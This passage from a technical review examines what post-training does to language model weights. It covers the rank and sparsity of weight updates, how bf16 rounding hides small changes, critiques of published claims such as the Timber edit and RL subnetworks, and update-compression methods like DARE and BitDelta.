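| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to chat | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 |
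| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base to code specialist | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base to maths specialist | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 |

Chat updates don't have a characteristic rank. At 1.5 billion parameters, the chat update is much more concentrated than the code and maths updates, but at 0.5 billion it is less concentrated than the code update (0.280 versus 0.194).

Rounding may have distorted the very low values for OLMo 2's DPO and RL stages. Developers usually store released weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that rounds each weight to about 8 significant bits. This adds a faint noise matrix to the update, which creates many tiny singular values. Altaf simulated the rounding error and counted the directions in each update that were stronger than any that rounding alone could produce. These made up 91–99% of the directions in most of the chat updates and 78% in Qwen2.5-1.5B's,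 but only 13% in OLMo 2's DPO update and 3% in its RL update, so Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from those two stages. Rounding could also have affected the near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues report, since those come from small updates in bf16 too. Altaf notes that Mukherjee and colleagues don't state their cutoff.

Qi and colleagues' larger survey covers 42 comparisons between checkpoints of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They report the stable rank itself, not its share of the maximum. It ranges from 10.7 to 382 for SFT updates and from 6.6 to 89 for most preference and RL updates. They give no values for random noise, but a random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in 7-billion-parameter models, has a stable rank of about 1,024.

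Two of the RL-trained models have updates with stable ranks near 200. These updates are also about 8% of the size of the weights, compared with 0.1–0.5% for the other updates from RL applied directly to a base model. The survey may have paired these two models with the wrong starting checkpoints. Qwen3-8B's whole chat update is also about 8%, and one of the two models is listed as a descendant of the Qwen3-8B base.

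The other model has 14 billion parameters, and its RL update is almost the same as the update of an SFT model from the same project. The parts of the two updates that link inputs to different outputs have a cosine of 0.98. Qi and colleagues attribute the match to shared data and matched computation. Matched training seems unlikely to explain so close a match, given that Altaf's two SFT runs on the same kind of data had a cosine of only 0.19. A shared error in the starting point would easily produce one.

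### Controls without alignment content

Testing whether alignment training changes the weights in a distinctive way requires comparing it with training that differs only in content. Altaf ran such comparisons on Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, training all the attention and MLP weights. The training data were instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, or the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article shuffled. Every run used the same optimiser settings and the same number of tokens, just under 2 million per pass over three passes.

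The control for preference training was the DPO run with half the preference pairs swapped, described in the previous section. The DPO runs used only Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Update | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M | Energy in strongest direction (Qwen, SmolLM2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 | 4.2%, 8.3% |
| Wikipedia text | 0.093 | 0.020 | 4.0%, 9.6% |
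| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 | 3.8%, 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia text | 0.042 | 0.009 | 9.0%, 21.0% |
| DPO | 0.053 | not run | 5.8% |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped | 0.055 | not run | 5.7% |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 | 0.6%, 0.5% |

On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates have nearly the same stable rank. On SmolLM2, stable rank does vary with the training data, and repeating the runs with new seeds and new data samples changed the values by at most 0.0003. But the instruction update falls between the Wikipedia and code updates, so instruction training doesn't stand out on either model.

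Python files are long, so the code runs had fewer than half as many optimiser steps as the instruction runs for the same number of tokens. Altaf therefore also trained on code for about as many steps as on instructions. This moved the code update's stable rank further from the instruction update's, to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2. These longer runs used about two and a half times as many tokens, so no single code run could match the instruction runs in both steps and tokens.

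The training data affects the directions of an update more than its rank. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of one update and those of another, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space. On SmolLM2, runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34–0.51 and runs on different kinds by 0.12–0.13, compared with 0.02 for random directions. Two updates can therefore have nearly the same singular values but change the model in mostly different directions.

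The stable rank of the DPO update was nearly the same with real preferences (0.053) as with half of them swapped (0.055), although only the model trained on real preferences had learned to favour the better answers. The overlap measure didn't distinguish the two either, since the real update overlapped by 0.27 with the swapped one and by 0.28 with a second real run. An update and its exact opposite span the same directions and so overlap perfectly, which means this measure can't detect a reversed preference.

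The ordinary cosine between updates keeps the sign, and it did separate the runs. It was 0.084 between the two real DPO runs and 0.001 between the second real run and the swapped one. This comparison is fairly clean because, in both cases, the two runs shared 16% of their training pairs. The first real run used exactly the same pairs as the swapped run, and the cosine between them was 0.040. An update's direction may therefore show what a model learned from preferences, but Altaf has only one swapped run on one model, so we can't tell how much of the cosine comes from the preferences.

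The scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates on both models, and nobody has explained why. A model can learn little from such text beyond which words are common. Altaf tested whether the strongest direction simply pushes the output towards frequent tokens. In late layers it does, but the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates do the same. Since scrambled text can produce a concentrated update, such an update is not evidence that a model has learned something coherent, let alone an assistant's style.

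These controls used small models, with 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters, and trained them on a few million tokens, whereas developers use millions of examples. Altaf repeated the main runs once and did not repeat the scrambled-text or swapped runs. The instruction runs computed loss only on the answers, while the Wikipedia and code runs computed it on every token. There is no RL control. A few strong directions and a long tail also occur in the released pairs, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but nobody has repeated the matched comparison between alignment data and other data at that scale.

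### The effective rank of the full weights

Wu and colleagues used rank to argue that post-training is superficial. They compared the effective rank of the full weight matrices, not of the update, in seven pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 30 billion parameters. In the layers they show, post-training barely changes the effective rank. An attention key matrix in Qwen3-14B has an effective rank of 935 in both versions, and the largest change shown is from 2,725 to 2,732. On average, the effective rank is about 85% of the maximum.

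They interpret the effective rank as the number of dimensions a matrix really uses. Since this number barely changes, they infer that post-training mostly preserves and recombines the directions from pretraining, and that the model keeps its pretrained knowledge. They present this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The inference doesn't follow, because the effective rank depends only on the singular values. Rotating all the outputs of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so the effective rank stays the same, but every output points in a new direction and the next layer receives something quite different. Qi and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that real post-training gains come mostly from changes of this general kind, which redirect connections and barely change their strengths.

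Weyl's inequality also gives a reason to expect little change in the singular values. Adding an update to a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the update's largest singular value. A small update therefore leaves the large singular values of the weights roughly where they were, however much it changes the model's behavior. The small ones can change more in proportion, so the overall effect has to be measured.

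Altaf compared the real updates with random updates of the same size. Post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B, consistent with the original measurement. But in seven pairs of base and chat models, the random updates also changed it by no more than 0.5%. In Qwen3-0.6B, this was true even of the random updates that destroyed most of the model's ability to solve maths problems. An almost unchanged effective rank therefore does not show whether an update was superficial, deep or ruinous.

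The real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so post-training doesn't move the weights at random. This difference is visible only by comparison with the random updates, and it doesn't show whether the structure in the real updates is deep.

Measuring the full weights before and after training is a poor way to learn about the update, because their stable rank also changes little. In Qi and colleagues' survey, the SFT update to MiMo-7B, a reasoning model, has a stable rank of 382, more than twice that of the base weights. Adding it raises the stable rank of the weights only from 178.5 to 184.3. Biderman and colleagues had also found high-rank updates that barely altered the singular values of the weights.

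### The Timber edit

Wu and colleagues also used the effective rank to edit chat models without training them. Their starting point was that post-training makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less varied over many attempts. They wanted to recover some of the base model's variety by undoing part of the update. Their method, called Timber, works on one matrix at a time:

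1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights and compute the singular values of the difference.
2. Compute the effective rank of this update and round it up to a whole number K.
3. Keep the K strongest directions and multiply the rest by a factor λ, with 0.2 as the recommended value. In a variant called Timber-L, λ is zero.
4. Add the edited update back to the base weights.

Timber raised all seven models' average scores on five benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.7 points. In thinking mode, where Qwen3 writes out long reasoning before answering, Qwen3-0.6B also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in hundreds of attempts.

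However, single benchmarks account for much of the average improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gain, nearly four fifths of the improvement came from HellaSwag, a common-sense test. For Qwen3-0.6B, a similar share came from GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. That test has only 198 questions, so a five-point gain is about ten more correct answers.

The edit is also very small. Because the effective rank of an update is close to its noise value, the cutoff K is high. In Qwen3-0.6B, it keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, so Timber alters only the remaining 1.1% of the energy. Altaf tested the edited model on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and found no measurable effect. With λ at 0.2, the share of problems solved in one attempt stayed at 62.3%, and the share solved at least once in eight attempts went from 85.1% to 85.3%.

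On GPQA-Diamond, Altaf found a change of +0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +4.0. This excludes the five-point gain, but not a smaller one, under Altaf's conditions, which differed from the original ones in the prompt, the scoring and the maximum answer length. Altaf did not test thinking mode, so this result does not address the gains reported there.

To see whether the choice of directions mattered, Altaf tried a stronger edit that used the stable rank as the cutoff and halved everything beyond it. This raised the GSM8K score on one attempt by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Shrinking the whole update evenly to the same final size, as in the previous section, raised it more, so selecting directions added nothing.

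Wu and colleagues had found that even shrinking the update gave results that were sensitive to the amount of shrinkage. For Llama 3.2 1B, keeping 95% of the update raised the average score slightly, from 27.6 to 27.9, but keeping 80% lowered it to 26.0. The best strength for an update evidently depends on the model and the test, and neither set of results supports choosing it by effective rank.

### Strong and weak directions in preference tuning

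If an update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, the two parts might have different effects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this for DPO and for the RL algorithm GRPO in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They trained rank-64 adapters on Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, in 12 settings. In every setting, a few singular values became distinctly larger than the others during training, while a tail of smaller ones remained.

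The overall concentration of the update changed little after the first measurements. In the main run, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median effective rank fell from 43.6, out of a maximum of 64 for these adapters, at step 31 to 41.5 at step 93, and ended at 42.0 after 837 steps.

The researchers then split two finished DPO adapters, one trained mostly on short, direct tasks and the other on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They separated each adapter's 16 strongest directions (the "head") from the remaining 48 (the "tail") and added each part separately to the base model. The head alone produced most of the change in behaviour, while the tail alone left the model behaving much like the base model. When they combined the head of one adapter with the tail of the other, the model behaved more like it did with the full adapter that had supplied the head.

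The head's influence may come partly from its size, because its directions are by definition the strongest and the experiment did not scale the two parts to the same norm. A fairer test would compare the head with an equally large part of the update from other directions.

The tail also mattered during training. When the researchers kept only the 16 strongest directions after each optimiser step, the model learned something but did far worse than with ordinary training, especially on tasks unlike the training data. Keeping only the tail produced almost no visible learning. Altaf's edits of Qwen3-0.6B suggest that the weaker directions of a finished update also contribute to performance. Deleting everything beyond the stable-rank cutoff removed 59% of the energy and lowered the score on 300 maths problems by 4.2 points.

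Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head forms because consistent preferences repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, while rarer or conflicting signals end up in the tail. To test this, they gave some prompts the answer pairs of other prompts, and the models' accuracy fell sharply when all the pairs were mismatched. But they did not measure how the mismatches affected the singular values, so the experiment doesn't show that consistent preferences create the head. Altaf's swapped DPO run is evidence against that explanation, at least as a complete one, because an update of almost the same shape formed with no overall preference to learn.

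It is also unclear how closely the head and tail of an adapter resemble those of an ordinary update. A rank-64 adapter has at most 64 directions, whereas the tail of an unrestricted update has hundreds or thousands. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that adapters introduce "intruder dimensions", strong new singular directions in the weights that full fine-tuning does not produce. Some of what Zhang and colleagues found in the head could therefore come from the adapter rather than from preference training.

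## Counting how many weights changed

The rank of an update describes the directions in which it acts, but not how many individual weights ended up with a new value. Researchers measure that with update sparsity, the share of weights that are the same before and after training:

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that differ) / (total number of weights).

A sparse update changes few of a model's weights. The trained model isn't sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their old values, most of which are not zero.

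### The first counts

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten released models with their checkpoints from before RL or preference training. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. In the table, GRPO, PPO and PRIME are RL algorithms, and KTO, ORPO and SimPO are methods related to DPO.

| Model after training | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
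| Mistral 7B (ORPO version) | ORPO | 76.9% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B (KTO version) | KTO | 81.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (SimPO version) | SimPO | 86.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |

In three SFT stages, by contrast, only 6–15% of the weights stayed the same. RL and preference training changed weights in nearly all the matrices. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors between other layers, hardly changed.

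The range is less certain than the table suggests. An appendix gives 53% for another version of the ORPO model. It also gives 76.4% instead of 86.5% for the SimPO model in the table, and lists 86.5% for a related model.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that RL trains a small "subnetwork" and leaves the rest unchanged. In a PRIME run with saved checkpoints, 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their starting values, and 20% ended up different.

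The proposed reason so many weights stay unchanged is that the model is trained on text it already finds likely. Fine-tuning a maths model on its own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, even though this is a form of SFT, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference in a GRPO run. The ORPO model fits this explanation poorly, because 77% of its weights stayed the same even though it was trained from a base model on answers it had not written.

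### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the weights that stay the same in normal training matter to the result. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then retrained it from the same starting checkpoint on the same data with all the other weights frozen. The two final models matched on 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. The models trained with frozen weights also scored slightly higher, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% on five reasoning tests with DPO, and scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500 with PRIME.

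These scores suggest that freezing the remaining weights does no harm. The agreement between the weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the frozen weights had not visibly changed in the first run and could not change in the second, so they agree automatically. If the DPO run left 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tülu model, the two runs agreed on only about two thirds of the weights that were free to differ.

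With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, agreement was 100%. But the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, was 0.0000005. A weight usually moves by about that much per step, so it would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. Many weights of the untrained starting model might pass the same test.

The researchers also compared the weights changed by different DPO runs, and those changed by a DPO run and a PRIME run. The table gives the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. Each row has two figures because this share depends on which run's changed weights are used as the total.

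| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

The overlap is well above chance in every row. But the chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is false for weights in bf16.

### How rounding hides small changes

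The bf16 format stores a number's sign, a power of two, and 7 further bits, which allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 (0.0156) and 1/32 (0.0313), where the spacing is 0.0156/128, or about 0.00012. Values are rounded to the nearest stored value, so a change smaller than half the spacing, about 0.00006, disappears.

Training steps in RL are much smaller than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values. Most developers use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so each step is roughly the size of the learning rate even when the gradient is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 needs about 60 steps in one direction before its bf16 value changes.

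Those 60 steps add up only if the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, as standard software does. It applies each step to "master weights" in float32, a 32-bit format whose spacing is 65,536 times finer than bf16's, and rounds a copy to bf16 for running the model. If the software kept only the bf16 weights, rounding would erase each step, no matter how many there were.

The spacing grows with the weight, so large weights need many more steps.

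| Weight | Spacing in bf16 | Smallest visible change | Steps of 0.000001 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | 244 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 3,906 |

This probably explains why normalisation layers hardly change, since their weights are often close to 1.

Rounding alone can make a dense update look sparse. Suppose that training changes every weight by a random amount, and that the weights and the changes both follow a normal distribution. The smallest visible change is on average about 0.28% of the weight, so the share of weights that look unchanged is approximately

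(2/π) · arctan(0.0028 / d),

where d is the relative size of the update before rounding. For d = 0.1%, this gives 78%. It gives 60% for d = 0.2%, 32% for 0.5%, and under 4% for 5%. Since RL updates are often below 0.5% and SFT updates often several percent, as mentioned earlier, a large difference in sparsity would appear even if both changed every weight at random.

### Counting exact matches

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 because it misses real changes in small weights. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than the tolerance, so a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Their test allows a difference of 0.1% of the weight's size. No two different bf16 values are that close, so the test amounts to checking whether the stored values are identical.

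When both files are in bf16, a fixed tolerance can only overstate sparsity. Zhu and colleagues say it can also understate sparsity by counting unchanged weights as changed, but their example uses the numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002, which bf16 can't store.

In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues cut the tolerance to 0.00000001. The share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96% to 72% for Eurus 7B and from 81% to 52% for the PPO model, but stayed at 68% for DeepSeekMath. The PPO model now ranked below DeepSeekMath, so one can't correct the published figures by subtracting a constant.

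Counting only exact matches as unchanged, Zhu and colleagues found that 36–92% of the weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. In Klear-Reasoner, an 8-billion-parameter model, the SFT stage left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the RL stage that followed left 69.5% unchanged. The lowest RL figures, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long RL training, more than 3,000 steps.

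The ranges for RL and SFT can overlap, however, so a sparsity figure alone is not enough to identify the training method. Among further checkpoints, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with 47%. They used the fixed tolerance, which can count more weights as unchanged than exact matching does. For DeepScaleR, an RL-trained maths model, it gave 77% rather than 54%.

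### Most unchanged weights did receive gradients

If rounding produces much of the sparsity, larger steps or a finer number format should remove it. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32 instead of bf16. The float32 models performed identically to the bf16 models, but their updates were not sparse at all.

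Two studies from 2026 measured the effect at individual training steps, to find ways to reduce the data sent when computers share weight updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The median weight magnitude in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018. At the learning rate they used, 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in one direction before its bf16 value changes.

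*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how many weights changed when the same updates to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were stored in different number formats. In a GRPO run, an average step changed 99.5% of the float32 master weights, but only 2.4% of the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bf16, 0.6% in bf16, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Small steps accumulate over a whole run, which is why comparisons of finished models find many more changed weights than these single-step figures show.

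On this evidence, a weight with the same bf16 value at the start and end of training has usually received many gradients, but its updates either cancelled out or added up to less than the rounding threshold. This contradicts the idea that RL leaves most of the network untouched.

The sparsity of the released files is still real in the sense that only the weights whose stored values changed contribute to the difference between the two models. Applying a list of those changes to the original model reproduces the trained model exactly.

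Part of the difference in sparsity between RL and SFT may come from the learning rate rather than the kind of feedback the model receives. RL usually needs a lower rate to remain stable, and in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. A fair test would train both ways with the same learning rate, optimiser and number of steps.

The choice of optimiser can affect the count even more. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models by RL with either AdamW or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes each step proportional to the gradient. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD changed 0.01%. When allowed to write long answers, the AdamW model scored 69.5% on average and the SGD model scored 70.0%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, AdamW changed 8.9% of the weights and gave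 a score of 58.2%, while SGD changed 0.06% and gave a score of 56.8%.

The paper, which shares four authors with the 2025 study, now attributes sparsity to small updates that rounding suppresses. AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, so more of them cross the threshold, while SGD leaves those steps tiny.

Two training runs can reach similar scores while changing very different numbers of weights, so the count doesn't measure how much a model had to learn. The SGD result suggests that changing very few weights can be enough to reach those scores. But Mukherjee and colleagues used the tolerance of 0.00001, so their count leaves out some changes to small weights. Resetting those weights to their old values and testing the model again would show whether the omitted changes matter.

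### Sparsity and forgetting

RL tends to damage a model's existing abilities less than SFT does, and the 2025 study suggested that RL's sparse updates might be the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea along with several others. In their float32 runs, RL performed just as well without any sparsity, so sparsity is an unlikely cause.

The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which measures how much their output probabilities differ, predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight change did. In experiments with a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of the size of the weight change explained 34–58%. For language models, it explained 71%. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, even though some small ones did.

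### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparser than they are, but argue that it can't fully explain the sparsity. Their training software accumulates steps in float32, so repeated RL steps in one direction would eventually change a weight in bf16 too. They propose three "gates" to explain why some weights move far enough to show in bf16 and others don't.

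The first is a limit on each step. RL trains on the model's own answers, which keeps the new output probabilities close to the old ones. If a step changes them by a KL divergence of at most K, then the norm of the weight change is at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the least influential of the changes that training makes. The proof assumes that μ is above zero but doesn't estimate it, so the limit could be very loose.

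The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights, which is supposed to steer the update away from the strongest singular directions. The third is rounding, which hides the small changes that remain elsewhere.

Part of the evidence for steering comes from five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data or algorithms. When two runs were compared in one layer, the weights that changed in both made up 55–60% of those that changed in either, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the attention matrices. They were less common among "principal weights", the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from its strongest singular directions, and more common among weights close to zero.

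Rounding could produce much of this pattern without any steering. Small weights change visibly after a few steps, while large ones take hundreds, so different runs will tend to show changes in the same small weights. Principal weights are likely to be large, so rounding hides their changes more often.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated some of the attention matrices without changing the model's outputs. In the rotated layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure causes the pattern. But a rotation also changes which entries of a matrix are small, so rounding would produce the same result. Comparing float32 master weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

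Another experiment trained only selected weights. After 320 steps of RL, the average score on four maths tests was 57.4% with all weights trainable, 53.8% with only the principal half, and 55.4% with only the other half. Training only the smallest 59% of the weights gave 56.7%. These results fit the theory, although the differences are modest. Rounding may have contributed too, since the model computes its outputs with bf16 weights and a small step has no immediate effect on a large weight.

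The large singular values stay stable after RL, but this is weaker evidence for steering because any small update leaves them stable, as the previous section explained.

Many of the same weights also change visibly more than once within a single run. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed earlier. If a random 0.6% of the weights changed at each step, the figure would be about 6%. Some of the repeated changes may come from weights near a rounding boundary that cross it back and forth.

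RL runs overlap much more in which weights they visibly change than in the direction of those changes. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two RL-trained maths models built on the same base, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found cosine similarities close to zero in nearly every layer. Averaging two RL models also lowered their maths performance, while averaging two SFT models raised it.

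The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. RL usually moves the weights less than SFT does, though the Qwen3-14B variants mentioned earlier are an exception. RL's visible changes recur in the same places more often than chance would predict, perhaps partly because of rounding. Neither point shows that a small group of weights controls a behaviour such as refusal. Researchers test that claim separately, by removing weights.

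### Checks before reporting a sparsity figure

1. Check the number format of both files. If one is in float32 and the other in bf16, convert both to bf16 first, because otherwise rounding alone will make almost every weight differ.
2. Count exact matches. If a tolerance is necessary for comparison with older work, report both figures.
3. Name the two checkpoints, and say whether the figure covers one training step or a whole run.
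4. List the matrices in the count. Wu and colleagues found that RL rarely changes the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors, so including it raises the sparsity.
5. Report the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps.
6. Add random noise with the same norm as the update to each base matrix, round the result to bf16, and count again. If the noise leaves a similar share of weights unchanged, the sparsity reflects only the size of the update. For very small updates this comparison is approximate, because rounding has already altered the norm.
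7. When measuring the overlap between two runs, calculate the chance level separately for weights of similar size.
8. Before claiming that training left some weights alone, compare the float32 master weights. Developers seldom release these, so for most published models the claim is impossible to check.

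## Storing the update in fewer bits

Compressing the update tests how much information it contains more directly than counting the changed weights does. If a much shorter description of the update produces a model that works equally well, some of the bits in the full update were unnecessary.

Most research on compression has a practical aim. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one base model can store the base model once and add a compressed update for each. In *Delta-CoMe*, Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted 50 versions of Llama 2 7B onto one 80 GB graphics processor, which can't hold even eight uncompressed versions. An uncompressed update in bf16 takes 16 bits per weight, or about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, so shrinking it to a sixteenth leaves one bit per weight.

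### Keeping the strongest directions

Low-rank truncation computes the singular values of each update matrix, keeps the k strongest directions and deletes the rest. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, this means storing about k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 128 directions take a sixteenth of the space. The squared error is the energy of the deleted directions,

‖ΔW − ΔWₖ‖² = σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²,

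and no other matrix of rank k comes closer to the update.

In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) refined this method by dividing a fixed storage budget among the matrices to keep the total squared error low, since some matrices need more directions than others. They then moved each matrix's share halfway back towards the average, because a small error in the weights doesn't guarantee a small error in the outputs. They also stored the directions at 4 bits per number.

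Ryu and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller language model, with a separate fine-tuned copy for each of eight language-understanding tasks. The full copies took 1.36 GB each and scored 89.4 on average. Compressed to 84 MB, they scored 89.2. At 3.9 MB the average fell to 80.3, mainly because the score on one task fell from 90.1 to 47.7 and on another from 92.2 to 75.9. Training on those two tasks took about 37 times as long as on the others, and the researchers suspect that the longer training produced larger updates.

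### Dropping most of the update at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced a cruder method called DARE, for "drop and rescale":

1. Set each entry of the update to zero with probability p.
2. Divide the surviving entries by 1 − p.
3. Add the result to the base weights.

The division keeps the layer's expected output the same. An entry ΔWᵢⱼ becomes ΔWᵢⱼ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

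(1 − p) · ΔWᵢⱼ/(1 − p) + p · 0 = ΔWᵢⱼ.

A layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the update's expected contribution to output i for a given input x is still the sum of ΔWᵢⱼxⱼ over j. Without the division, that expected contribution would shrink to 1 − p times its original size.

This argument covers only the average over many random choices, in a single layer. Any one choice also adds an error to output i, with variance

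p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ² xⱼ².

At p = 0.9 the factor in front is 9, so the error matrix has about three times the norm of the update, and at p = 0.99 about ten times. The model can still work because the errors in different entries are independent and partly cancel in each output, whereas a trained update lines up with the inputs that the layer usually receives. But the error must stay small compared with the base weights. Dropping 90% of an update that is 0.5% of the size of the weights adds an error of 1.5%, while for a 10% update the error is 30%.

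The results fit this arithmetic. Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the updates in several SFT models with little loss of performance. Dropping 99% worked for the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a maths model built on Llama 2, but failed for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. When they dropped 90% of the updates in the 7-billion-parameter version and rescaled the rest, the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors before and after the change stayed above 0.95 in every layer. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.68.

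DARE failed completely on a much larger update. WizardCoder-Python-13B descends from a Code Llama model, which is a Llama 2 model trained on 500 billion more tokens of code. Yu and colleagues deliberately measured WizardCoder's update from Llama 2 instead of from Code Llama. Many entries of this update exceeded 0.01, while most entries of the update from Code Llama were below 0.0002. Dropping only 10% of the larger update cut the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 63.4% to zero.

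Keeping the largest entries usually worked less well than keeping a random selection. Rescaling them as well was worse still, because the factor 1/(1 − p) is correct only when the kept entries are a random sample. At p = 0.7, rescaling the largest entries cut one 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 46.7% to 0.4%.

Yu and colleagues also dropped 10% of the fine-tuned weights, rather than of the update, and WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. They concluded that SFT unlocks abilities the base model already has rather than adding new ones. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two deletions differ so much in size. Dropping a random tenth of a weight matrix and rescaling the rest changes the matrix by about a third of its norm, far more than most chat updates do.

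### One sign bit per weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept every entry of the update but stored only its sign. The compressed update is

α · sign(ΔW),

where α is a single number for the whole matrix. The squared error is the sum of (|ΔWᵢⱼ| − α)², which is smallest when α is the mean absolute value of the entries. A second step keeps the signs fixed and adjusts each matrix's α until the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short pieces of web text. For a 70-billion-parameter model this takes about ten minutes.

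The signs of an update's entries preserve much of the update. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the sign matrix captures 64% of the update's energy and has a cosine of about 0.80 with it, while the cosine for DARE at p = 0.9 is about 0.32.

The table shows Llama 2 7B Chat with its update compressed in several ways. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and in MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. A rank-128 approximation of the update takes about as much memory as the sign bits.

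| Update added to Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Full chat update | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs, mean absolute value as scale | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Signs, adjusted scale | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Truncated to rank 128 | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
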